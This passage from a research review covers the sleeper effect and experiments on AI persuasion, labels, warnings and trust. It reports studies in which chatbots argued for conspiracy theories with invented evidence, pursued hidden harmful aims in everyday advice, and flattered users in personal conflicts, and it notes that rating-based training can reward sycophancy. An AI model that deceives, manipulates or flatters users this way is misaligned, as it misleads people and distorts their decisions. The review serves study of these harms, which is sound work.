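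The last experiment, with 400 students, closely replicated Gruder and colleagues' study. An editor's note said that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. The researchers reached 294 of them by telephone six weeks later. Agreement with the article had risen by 0.30 among students who read the note after the article, and had fallen slightly, by 0.08, among those who read the note first. Among those who read a shortened article with the note at the end, agreement rose by 0.23, which could be due to chance. Only 8.4% of the students correctly recalled what the note said.

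The sleeper effect exists, but it takes a specific procedure to produce it. Readers have to identify the arguments, then learn the reason to doubt the message, and then judge the source's trustworthiness before giving their opinion. Much of the best evidence also comes from testing a single message, an article about the four-day week.

### What the pooled evidence shows

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 over time, while agreement with doubted messages rose by 0.08. But agreement rose by the same amount among people who had read no message. On average, the data therefore show a relative sleeper effect, with no sign of an absolute one.

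Results varied widely around this average. When the discounting cue followed the message and people were able and motivated to think about the arguments, agreement rose by about 0.25, clearly more than it did without a message. The rise was nearly the same whether researchers judged ability and motivation by repetition of the message (0.24), the topic's practical consequences for the reader (0.26) or the reader's prior knowledge (0.25). When the cue came first, the corresponding changes ranged from −0.06 to 0.02. A rise of 0.25 is modest, but it is about as large as the usual decline in the influence of a message from a trusted source.

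The kind of cue also mattered. Notes disclaiming the message led to an average rise of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for unreliable sources. Timing explains part of this gap, because the notes always came after the message. Unreliable sources named after the message led to a rise of 0.09, which could be due to chance. The length of the delay made no detectable difference.

Agreement did not rise after an early cue, partly because people had accepted some of the message straight away and went on accepting it. Across the conditions that did not favour a sleeper effect, including those with an early cue, the message had an initial effect of 0.29 compared with no message. In the favourable conditions, the initial effect was 0.11. The lack of a later rise is therefore not a reason to put warnings first.

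The pooled studies also had weaknesses that averaging cannot fix. Half of them had 27 or fewer people in the group that received the discounting cue, too few to detect a small effect reliably, and nearly nine in ten used university students. The researchers found no sign that journals had published only the successful studies. Hannah and Sternthal (1984) found large rises in persuasion with the cue placed first, after drawing participants' attention to both the message and the source. So although the cue's timing strongly influences the effect, the cue may not have to come after the message.

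### Dissociation or faster decay

Pratkanis and colleagues thought dissociation could not explain why the order mattered. If the link between message and source weakens with time, it should weaken whichever came first. They instead proposed differential decay, in which the message and the cue each have their own influence, like two opposing speeches, and a sleeper effect appears when the cue's influence fades faster. The idea draws on experiments by Miller and Campbell (1959), in which people heard two opposing messages in a row. The second message had more influence right away, but the first had more influence later.

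They drew this as a pair of curves without giving a formula, but a simple version makes the idea easier to follow. Let *M* be the number of points by which the message first moves opinion, and *C* the number of points by which the cue first pulls it back. If the message's influence halves every *m* weeks and the cue's every *c* weeks, then after *t* weeks:

observed effect = *M* × ½^(*t*/*m*) − *C* × ½^(*t*/*c*)

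Suppose the message's effect starts at 20 points and halves every eight weeks, while the cue's effect halves every two weeks. The effect of a strong cue starts at 20 points, and that of a weak cue starts at 4.

| Weeks later | Message with no cue | Message with strong cue | Message with weak cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
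| 16 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Only the strong cue gives an absolute sleeper effect. In general, the observed effect rises at first only if *C*/*c* is greater than *M*/*m*, which here means that the cue must start with more than a quarter of the message's strength. The rise is temporary because the message is fading all along. Agreement followed this pattern in the sixteenth experiment by Pratkanis and colleagues, rising at short delays and then falling again. The doubted message can catch up with the same message without a cue, but it never overtakes it.

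Evidence on the order of message and cue favours differential decay, although a supporter of dissociation could reply that people link a late cue to the message more loosely. Memory tests don't show which explanation is right. In the 11 datasets that recorded memory for the cue, the rise in influence was larger where fewer people remembered it, which fits forgetting and dissociation and is compatible with differential decay. Kumkale and Albarracín note that an experimenter can't easily tell a lost memory from one that is hard to retrieve. Kelman and Hovland's reminder doesn't identify the right explanation either, because it could have restored a weakened link between cue and message or raised new doubt.

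People may also ignore a cue about a source's credibility if it comes after the message. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) gave 435 people a fictitious news report about the closure of a waterworks. The report accused a company of dumping chemicals and later withdrew the accusation. The accusation and its withdrawal each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. The sources' credibility affected how much participants continued to believe the accusation if they learned about it before reading each statement, but not if they learned about it afterwards. The researchers argue that people build an understanding of events as they read and don't spontaneously revise it when they later learn about the source.

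This narrows the conditions for a sleeper effect. The cue should come late, but a late cue often creates no doubt unless something draws attention to it. The trustworthiness ratings probably did this in the experiments that found the effect.

Remembering a source may sometimes also make a message more persuasive. *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes a new kind of sleeper effect, in which weak messages from credible speakers gain influence over time. This version could be more relevant to people who already trust their AI assistant.

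### Labels and disclosures on AI messages

If people distrust AI, telling them that an AI wrote a message should work as a discounting cue. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message from GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, so that any effect of the label would be easy to see. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

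The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose about as much with the AI label as with no label (an estimated difference of 0.1 points), and about one point less than with the human label, which could be chance. Most people believed the label, but it had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was. Older participants were a partial exception, as their support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

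Gallegos and colleagues measured support only immediately after people read the message, so they could not have seen a sleeper effect. Their result also makes one unlikely. Allowing for statistical error, the AI label could have reduced the message's 9.7-point effect by at most about 1.7 points compared with no label. Even if the message later regained all of that, it would by then have lost more through ordinary fading. However, the label called the AI an expert, which may have offset some distrust. A label that named an unreliable model or a partisan sponsor might have worked differently.

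People may care less about who wrote a message than about what the writer wants. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An LLM then argued against it. In the standard conversation, participants were not told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and average belief fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. Among the 132 people who were told, it fell 9.1 points.

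After adjusting for initial beliefs, the researchers estimated that disclosure reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. Disclosure probably weakened the effect only a little, but the experiment can't rule out a loss of more than half. Presenting the conversation as a debate did not noticeably weaken the effect either. Instructing the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning did, cutting the drop in belief to 3.8 points. The arguments seem to have produced most of the effect, so information about the speaker had less influence on it.

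AI persuades people who already distrust it somewhat less, but it still has most of its effect on them. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, went with about two more points of belief change. People with fairly low trust still moved 10.7 points further than a control group.

Shoppers responded to disclosure in much the same way. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to steer people towards sponsored products. People who saw a "Sponsored" label and were told that the chatbot would promote some products chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time. That was 5.7 percentage points lower than for people who got neither, a difference that could be due to chance.

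In all these studies, the best estimate is that the cue reduced the message's influence little or not at all, so there is little or no suppressed influence to return later. The immediate result already shows most of the influence the message will ever have, and that influence will probably fade as usual.

### Warnings that do reduce persuasion

A better test would use a warning that reduces persuasion at first. Orchinik and Rand's warning roughly halved belief change, which leaves plenty of influence to recover. But participants received it before the conversation, and in the older research, cues given before the message rarely led to a later rise in influence.

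Research on false news gives a reason not to rely on that pattern. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) showed people 15 headlines, three of which the researchers had made up. One group had to click through a warning before each false headline, a second saw the warning underneath it, and a third learned that it was false only after rating its accuracy. Two weeks later, 418 people rated the false headlines again in a second survey, without warnings.

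At first, people who saw the early warning rated false headlines that suited their own party 1.3 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had not yet been warned. They rated those that suited the other party 0.7 points lower. Two weeks later the two groups no longer differed detectably, and people were again readier to believe stories that favoured their side. The early warning still had a small advantage of 0.3 points over the warning printed underneath. By the end of the second survey, participants on average judged 1.36 of the three invented stories to be true, although the researchers had told all of them that the stories were false. Ratings of the true headlines hardly changed.

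This looks like an absolute sleeper effect after an early cue, which we would not expect from the pooled evidence. Grady and colleagues had hoped that an early warning would prevent one. The experiment had no group that went unwarned throughout, so it can't show how much protection remained after two weeks. Familiarity may also have contributed, since people tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. Among people who had seen the early warning, those who remembered a headline more clearly believed it more. They may have remembered the story and forgotten the warning, as the theory predicts, or they may have believed the headline because it was familiar.

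A headline also differs from a conversation because it makes one claim, which people can remember whole, while a chatbot's case may depend on a dozen facts that they mostly forget. The fading of AI persuasion therefore limits how much influence a doubted conversation could regain. At the rate seen in the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a 10-point effect falls to about 4 points in a month. If a warning halves the initial effect, people start at 5 points. Even if the warning has worn off completely a month later, they should be at about 4 points, level with people who weren't warned but lower than where they started. That would be a relative sleeper effect. For an absolute one, the warning would have to hold the initial effect below 4 points.

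After longer delays, almost none of the effect may remain. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to make a new donation decision about four and a half months after a conversation about Save the Children, and could no longer detect any effect of the AI.

No study of AI persuasion appears to have varied a discounting cue and then measured beliefs again after a delay. The existing follow-ups can't substitute for such a study. Participants in the 2025 experiment read a debriefing at the end of the first session, which may have given them a reason to doubt what the AI had said. But everyone read it, and they had all given their opinions beforehand, so there is no way to separate its effect from the ordinary fading of the AI's influence.

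The older research suggests that an absolute sleeper effect would be most likely in a case like this. Someone talks at length with an assistant about a decision that matters to them, such as which pension to choose, and follows the arguments closely. They learn only afterwards that a pension company paid for the recommendation, and they immediately reject the advice. Some weeks later, they remember the arguments for that pension better than they remember who paid for the recommendation.

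## Trust in AI after a single persuasive conversation

In three sets of experiments published in 2026, researchers asked people how much they trusted AI before and after one persuasive conversation. The results seem inconsistent. Trust rose after conversations about conspiracy theories, hardly differed between people who had and had not read a warning, and fell in a study of manipulative advice. But the researchers asked at different points, and participants knew very different things about the conversation when they answered. Someone who learns that a company paid for a chatbot's pension advice, for example, has a reason to think less of that chatbot, and perhaps of AI in general.

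### Trust rose whether the AI promoted a theory or refuted it

Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the Kennedy assassination. They excluded firm believers and firm sceptics by keeping only people who put the theory's likelihood between 25% and 75%. In the first study, 1,092 people talked for about five minutes with a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained to almost never refuse a request. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the theory with half of the participants and against it with the other half, and allowed it to invent evidence in both cases.

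Belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the AI promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the AI refuted it. Participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7, before and straight after the conversation. Trust rose by 0.52 points when the AI promoted the theory and by 0.37 when the AI refuted it. The consent form had mentioned that information in the study might not be accurate, but nobody had yet told the participants who heard the AI promote the theory that it might have lied to them.

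Trust in the AI did not rise more after the refutations, even though they were more accurate. An automated fact-check gave the AI's claims an average of 79 out of 100 when it was refuting a theory and 70 when it was promoting one. About 20% of its claims for the theories scored below 40, compared with 10% of its claims against them. Yet participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger (4.11 vs. 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information (6.15 vs. 5.14 out of 10), and found it more collaborative. They thought the two were about equally unbiased.

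Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI that argued against a theory had the harder social task. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so arguing against one also meant questioning their judgement. Congruity theory predicts that such a speaker will lose some esteem, but it doesn't explain why trust went up even among the people the AI disagreed with.

### How firm the difference is

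The rise in both groups is much better established than the difference between them. The gap of 0.15 points corresponds to a *g* of 0.09 (*g* is a standardised effect almost identical to *d*). Its *p*-value is .028, so a gap at least this large would turn up about three times in a hundred if there were no real difference. Costello and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison (committed to it before seeing the data), and it was one of six secondary comparisons. After a standard correction for six comparisons, the result would fall well short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

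The second study used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 people and found a gap of the same size, with a *p*-value of .078. The evidence for the gaps looked stronger in the January 2026 version of the article, which reported *p*-values of .006 and .046. The weaker figures come from the July 2026 revision.

According to one sentence in the July version, the pooled results show trust rising more after the AI refutes a theory, which contradicts the article's abstract and discussion. The sentence may be misworded, or the results may have gone the other way in the fourth study, which was added in the revision and used four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Until a correction or the supplementary tables settle this, it would be unwise to cite this work as showing that people trust AI more when it misleads them. The safer reading is that they did not trust it less when it misled them.

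Another limitation is that every participant talked with an AI that was trying to persuade them. Trust might have risen by the same 0.4 points after any fluent and attentive conversation, such as one about gardening. People may also have reported more trust the second time because they had just had a pleasant conversation and thought the question was about it.

How much such a rise matters in practice depends on whether it makes the next conversation more persuasive. In the earlier analysis by Costello and others, each extra point of trust went with about two more points of belief change. At that rate, a half-point rise in trust would add about one point to the effect of a later conversation. The added effect could be even smaller, because initial trust in AI did not consistently alter the results in the present experiments.

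### Spillover to other theories and to official explanations

The conversations also changed beliefs that nobody had discussed. Participants answered a standard questionnaire about secret plots in general before and after talking about their chosen theory. Their agreement with it rose after the AI promoted a single theory and fell after the AI refuted one. The study had no neutral conversation for comparison, so it is uncertain how much of the difference between the groups came from promotion and how much from refutation.

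*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with people who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Both experiments took place within days of the event. Half of the participants talked with a Gemini model that argued against their suspicions, a quarter read a list of 15 sourced facts, and a quarter had a neutral conversation in which they debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

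After the conversation about Kirk, people trusted the official explanation of his death 5.1 points more, out of 100, than people who had talked about pets (plausible range 2.3 to 8.0). They trusted it only 2.2 points more than people who had read the facts, which could be chance. A conversation may therefore build little more trust in officials than a well-sourced page. In the Trump experiment, trust was 2.4 points higher than after the talk about pets, which could also be chance, and no higher than after reading the facts. Costello and colleagues point out that there was no clear official explanation yet, so people had little to trust.

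Trust in the official account is only a secondary outcome. A person who becomes less convinced of a cover-up will almost by definition trust the official account more, so the 5.1-point gain partly reflects the change in the target belief. It doesn't show that people came to trust the police or the government more on other matters. Whether the gain is good depends on whether the official account is right and the AI's facts are accurate. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered.

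Beliefs about later events are a stricter test of spillover. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman hiding on Trump's property, and the researchers questioned 270 of the original suspicious participants about the new incident. Those who had talked with the debunking AI had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. The Kirk experiment did not repeat this result. A month later, after an attack on a church in Michigan, people who had talked with the debunking AI were as suspicious about the attack as everyone else. They scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but when the researchers adjusted for who had come back to the survey, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and could be due to chance.

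Costello and colleagues asked about trust in AI only at the start of their study, and repeated four other measures afterwards. They could have measured how a persuasive conversation changes trust in AI by asking about it again and comparing the results with those of participants who talked with the AI about cats and dogs.

### A general warning and general trust

In the conspiracy experiments, the only hint that people might be misled was the line in the consent form. Orchinik and Rand gave some of their participants a much plainer hint before the conversation. They combined two experiments. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

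In the second experiment, some participants read the general warning and also learned which side the AI had been told to argue for. The extra detail made no detectable difference. The warning with this detail reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone.

General trust was 0.83 points out of 100 lower among warned participants than unwarned ones, with a plausible range from 2.35 points lower to 0.69 points higher. Orchinik and Rand correctly describe this as no significant reduction, but a small reduction remains possible. The gap of 0.15 points between promoting and refuting a conspiracy theory, on a scale from 1 to 7, is equivalent to 2.5 points out of 100. The warning could have lowered general trust by nearly that much, so the two articles could be describing effects of about the same size, one as a finding and the other as an absence of harm.

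Dropout could also have hidden a small loss of trust. In the second experiment, 7.9% of the unwarned participants left before the end, compared with 11.6% of those who had learned which side the AI would take. This difference could be due to chance, and excluding the more specific warning hardly changed the estimated effect on persuasion. But if the warning made some people distrustful enough to leave the conversation, the final average doesn't include their distrust.

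Even the largest plausible loss of trust is small for a warning that halved persuasion. This is a little surprising, because the warning described a weakness of LLMs in general without singling out the one participants were about to use. Perhaps most people already knew that AI could be biased and needed only a reminder. It may also matter that the warning described bias only as a possibility, and nobody later showed participants which of the AI's claims had been one-sided.

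### Showing people the manipulation as it happens

Smith and other researchers have tested a much more pointed form of disclosure, building on an earlier experiment about hidden aims. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most conditions, the model had a hidden aim that could harm or benefit the user. For example, a person who asked whether to start investing might be steered towards putting more money into risky investments. The researchers called their classification of these tactics and aims PUPPET, and measured how far each conversation moved the belief the model was targeting.

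Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could predict how much people's beliefs changed. The correlations were close to zero, except for one of 0.14 for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was. LLMs that read the conversation and predicted the person's final belief did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. As in the DeepMind evaluation, signs of manipulation in the text predicted belief change poorly. If these trained tools can't detect which conversations will change people's beliefs, users probably can't either.

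Unlike the other experiments on trust, the one by Shen and colleagues included assistants with no hidden aim. They also asked all participants afterwards whether the assistant had good intentions. They used the data to study how to predict belief change, but the dataset is public, so other researchers could use it to compare trust in honest and manipulative assistants.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) kept only the harmful aims and added an interface, DISARM, that exposed them. Its 488 American participants each asked a Google Gemini model for advice on a topic they had chosen, and exchanged at least seven messages with it. For 250 of them, it looked like any other chatbot. The other 238 saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure in it as emotional,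 cognitive or social. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and brought up an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

The tags were unusually reliable because the software took them from the agent's own plan for each reply. A commercial product monitoring someone else's chatbot would have no access to those plans. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, their classifier's labels hardly matched those of human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

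Without the disclosures, people moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the agent was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. The disclosures also changed how participants rated the agent and its advice, on a scale from 1 to 7, before the researchers explained the deception.

| Rating | Without disclosures | With disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
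| The agent was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| The agent was reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| The agent was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| I plan to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

People who had seen no disclosures rated the agent's intentions favorably, even though it had been instructed to steer them towards something harmful. Like the participants who heard false arguments for a conspiracy theory, most hadn't noticed the manipulation. When the disclosures did make people notice, their opinion of the agent's ability fell less than their opinion of its honesty and motives. Research on warmth and competence would lead us to expect this, since manipulating people can take skill.

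Plans to act on the advice also fell less than trust in the agent's intentions. Some people apparently concluded that the agent was trying to use them but that its advice might still be worth following. Around 40% of the messages from people who could see the tags were cooperative or passive, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives. People who cooperated more moved further towards the agent's aim (a correlation of 0.28), though they may have been easier to persuade to begin with.

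### What lowered trust in AI as a whole

Smith and colleagues asked four questions about AI assistants in general, also on scales from 1 to 7, before the conversation and again at the end of the study.

| AI assistants in general | Without disclosures | With disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful and competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| Have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
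| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without checking it | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Every average fell, and only the drop from 4.60 to 4.54 is small enough that it could be due to chance. Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative agent reduced general trust in AI whether or not people had seen the disclosures.

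The order of the questions makes this hard to accept. After the conversation and the first ratings, the researchers told all participants that the agent had instructions to manipulate, and what its aim was. Participants then rated the advice again, judged how morally wrong the aim was, and explained their judgement in writing. They answered the questions about AI in general last. For people without disclosures, the fall in trust could therefore reflect any or all of the conversation, the revelation and the moral judgement task, and the design cannot separate their effects.

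The other ratings suggest that the revelation caused most of the drop in trust. Before it, the people without disclosures had thought fairly well of the agent. Afterward, their rating of the advice's accuracy fell by 0.98 points, their rating of its bias rose by 0.98, and their plans to act on it fell by 0.61. A conversation they had found helpful seems unlikely to have already damaged their trust in AI. The conspiracy experiments suggest it may even have raised their trust, in which case the revelation lowered it by more than the table shows. Still, some people may have felt uneasy after the conversation without being able to say why, and a question about AI just before the revelation would have detected that.

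This objection does not apply to the comparison between the two groups, because both got the same revelation. Belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points among people who had seen the disclosures and by 0.06 among those who had not. On that question, watching the manipulation as it happened lowered general trust beyond the effect of the revelation. The groups did not differ detectably on the other three questions.

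Finding out early also had a lasting effect on how people saw the advice. Once both groups knew everything, those who had seen the disclosures rated its accuracy at 3.15, compared with 3.93 for the others. Their intention to act on it averaged 2.81, compared with 3.63. So people who learned only at the end that the agent had been manipulating them still trusted its advice a fair amount. This is consistent with research on late discounting cues, which suggests that people don't readily revise what they have already accepted.

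### Whether people learn that they were misled

The figures below use a single scale from 0 to 100 so the results are easier to compare. For the DISARM study, they are averages across the four general questions.

| Conversation | What people knew when they last rated AI | Change in general trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI promoted a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | Only that information in the study might not be accurate | +8.7 |
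| AI refuted a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | Only that information in the study might not be accurate | +6.2 |
| Political persuasion (Orchinik and Rand) | That AI can mislead, for those who read the warning | −0.8 compared with no warning |
| Harmful advice, no disclosures (Smith and colleagues) | That the agent had manipulated them, from the end of the study | −4.5 |
| Harmful advice, with disclosures (Smith and colleagues) | That the agent had manipulated them, from the middle of the conversation | −7.4 |

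The simplest explanation is that people judge AI by how the conversation seemed. A persuasive conversation usually seems informative because it is full of claims they had not heard and answers to their objections, so their trust rises whether or not the claims are true. Trust falls when someone shows them that this particular conversation misled them. A general warning has little effect because they learn that AI can mislead but still have no proof that it misled them.

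The experiments in this comparison also differ in other ways. Participants in Costello and colleagues' first study were about 59 on average, while most in the DISARM study were under 46. The first group argued about old mysteries, while the second asked for advice about their own lives, where being misled is more of a personal affront. The survey questions also differed, and learning that an AI was dishonest will change people's answers about whether AI is honest more than their answers about trust in general.

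If the explanation is right, trust should have dropped in the conspiracy experiments as soon as participants learned what the AI had done. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and then talked with a second AI that corrected the false claims one by one. The researchers then asked them again about the theory, but not about trust.

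The belief fell by 17.7 points in the first study, to 5.8 points below its starting level. People who had just learned that one chatbot might have lied to them were evidently still willing to listen to another. The written notice may have accounted for some of the fall, since it had already told them that some of the claims were false. But if learning about the deception had destroyed their trust in AI, a correction from an AI should not have worked so well.

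The DISARM results fit with this. The disclosures lowered trust in the agent's intentions by 1.5 points out of 7, while the extra loss on the four general questions averaged less than 0.2. People seem to blame the chatbot that misled them, or whoever gave it its instructions, much more than AI in general. This distinction offers little protection to someone who uses one assistant for everything, because they go back every day to the assistant they would need to doubt.

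Ordinary users also get no debriefing. Before they were corrected, Costello and colleagues' participants had heard a case with many false claims and trusted AI somewhat more than they had a few minutes earlier. Ordinary users stay in that position after a misleading conversation unless a tool like DISARM or some outside event exposes it. None of the three research teams asked about trust again on a later day, so we don't know how long the increase lasts.

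## Warmth and flattery in a single conversation: liking, trust and the wish to return

People in the conspiracy experiments trusted AI more after talking with it, perhaps only because the conversation was pleasant. Other researchers have tested the effects of a pleasant conversation, either by making an assistant friendlier or having it take the user's side.

### What designers put in and what users see

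Users sometimes perceive warmth in an assistant that its designers didn't try to add. *Personalized to Persuade* tested a neutral assistant that had no instructions to be friendly. People rated its answers 4.24 out of 7 for warmth when it explained things plainly, and 4.73 when it used examples from their own work or hobbies.

Flattery concerns what the assistant tells people about themselves. Researchers use "sycophancy" for an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. A reply can flatter in a neutral tone, by saying that someone's behaviour was justified, and a friendly reply can criticise.

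### Flattery about a personal conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first checked how often 11 leading models took the user's side. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had blamed the poster in all of these cases, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

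Cheng and colleagues first published two experiments with 1,604 people in a 2025 preprint. The journal version adds a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had left someone out, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. According to the preprint, one version of the model was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

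The table compares the flattering version with the critical one. Differences are in points on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust). The last column gives results for 804 other people, who only imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

| Outcome | Live conversation: difference (plausible range) | Live conversation: % | Imagined dispute: % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | +25 | +62 |
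| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | −10 | −28 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | +9 | +9 |
| Trust in the assistant's ability | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | +8 | +6 |
| Trust in the assistant's morals | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) | +9 | +6 |
| Wish to use it again for similar questions | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) | +13 | +13 |

Flattery affected people's judgement of a conflict much less when they had lived through it than when they had imagined it, but its effect on trust was no smaller. Perhaps people have firmer views about their own quarrels but are just as ready to think well of an adviser who approves of them.

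None of these experiments included a neutral assistant, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the flattering assistant may have gained trust, or the critical one may have lost it. Congruity theory predicts that an assistant will lose trust if it condemns someone who thinks well of themselves. Asking participants how much they trusted AI in general, before and after the conversation, would have helped to distinguish a gain from a loss.

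How much harm the flattery did in the live conversations is also hard to tell. In the imagined disputes, the flattering reply contradicted the forum's verdict, so people who felt more in the right were wrong by that standard. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, and the critical assistant had instructions to condemn people whatever they had done. Some people may have had nothing to apologise for. The drop in willingness to make amends comes from comparing two biased assistants, and a fair one might have left people somewhere in between.

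Participants didn't seem to recognise the bias. Some called the flattering assistant "objective" or "fair", and according to the preprint, such remarks were about equally common for both versions.

### Why ratings reward flattery

Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of replies, so that the model produces more replies like the highly rated ones. If people give higher ratings to an assistant that takes their side, this training can make a model more flattering without anyone intending it. Checking whether users come back would not reveal the problem, because flattery also increased the wish to return. Ratings and return rates would both make the product look improved.

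Neither figure measures the effect on the other person in the quarrel, who does not rate the assistant. Participants also wrote letters to that person, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

Cheng and colleagues think that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. The high rates of approval they found fit this explanation but don't prove it, since models could also learn to flatter from the text they are trained on. Participants in the live study rated a whole conversation about a personal matter, while developers often collect ratings of single replies on all sorts of subjects, so the half-point advantage in quality may be larger or smaller in developers' ratings.

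### More trust without more influence

In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people read the same kind of replies to imagined disputes. The researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was a person rated their trust in the adviser's morals 1.09 points higher and their trust in its ability 0.56 points higher. They also rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher and were more willing to return for advice.

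Yet the label had no detectable effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. It raised moral trust more than flattery did in the same experiment (0.68 points), so if trust largely determined influence, the label should have changed people's judgements too. People who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more by flattery, but this is an association, and they may have called the adviser objective because they agreed with it.

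In the imagined disputes, half of the 804 participants read a reply written in the casual style of a close friend, and half read a more machine-like version with the same content. The friendly style didn't detectably change their judgement of the dispute. According to the journal article, flattery raised moral trust less when the tone was friendly, by an estimated 0.57 points, but the plausible range reaches zero. The preprint reports the same figures for the wish to return, so one of the two versions may contain an error.

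### Greetings, praise and emojis

*Personalized to Persuade* tested a friendly style on a question of public spending. Its 407 participants, all in the UK, read about a fictional city planning to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then asked an assistant a list of prepared questions, and it argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards they made both judgements again.

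The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. In its warm version, it opened its answers with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. In its tailored version, it explained the arguments with comparisons from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Perceived warmth (1 to 7) | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Switched from approving to rejecting the budget (% of everyone) | Same switch (% of those who first approved) |
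|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 4.24 | 11.5 | 40 | 60 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.73 | 4.4 | 38 | 54 |
| Warm, not tailored | 5.37 | 4.0 | 41 | 58 |
| Warm, tailored | 5.46 | 8.2 | 44 | 56 |

Without tailoring, warmth reduced the assistant's effect on confidence by 7.7 points, after adjustment for differences between participants (plausible range 1.1 to 14.3). With tailoring, warmth seemed to add 4.0 points, and averaged over both, it reduced the effect by 1.9 points, but either result could be chance. The evidence that warmth weakens persuasion therefore comes from comparing two groups of 102 people. The researchers suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis made the assistant seem less able, but they tested neither explanation.

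Warmth did not detectably change trust. The results are compatible with a change of between −0.27 and 0.34 points, on a seven-point scale, in how comfortable people felt relying on the assistant. For belief in its honesty, the range is −0.33 to 0.19. Both ranges exclude an increase as large as the one Cheng and colleagues found for flattery, although the two teams used different questions. Approval probably increases trust more than greetings and emojis do.

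The researchers called their honesty scale "competent trust", but participants used it to rate whether the assistant was honest, unbiased and a source of integrity. The scale's association with persuasion is therefore weak evidence that people are persuaded by assistants they consider competent.

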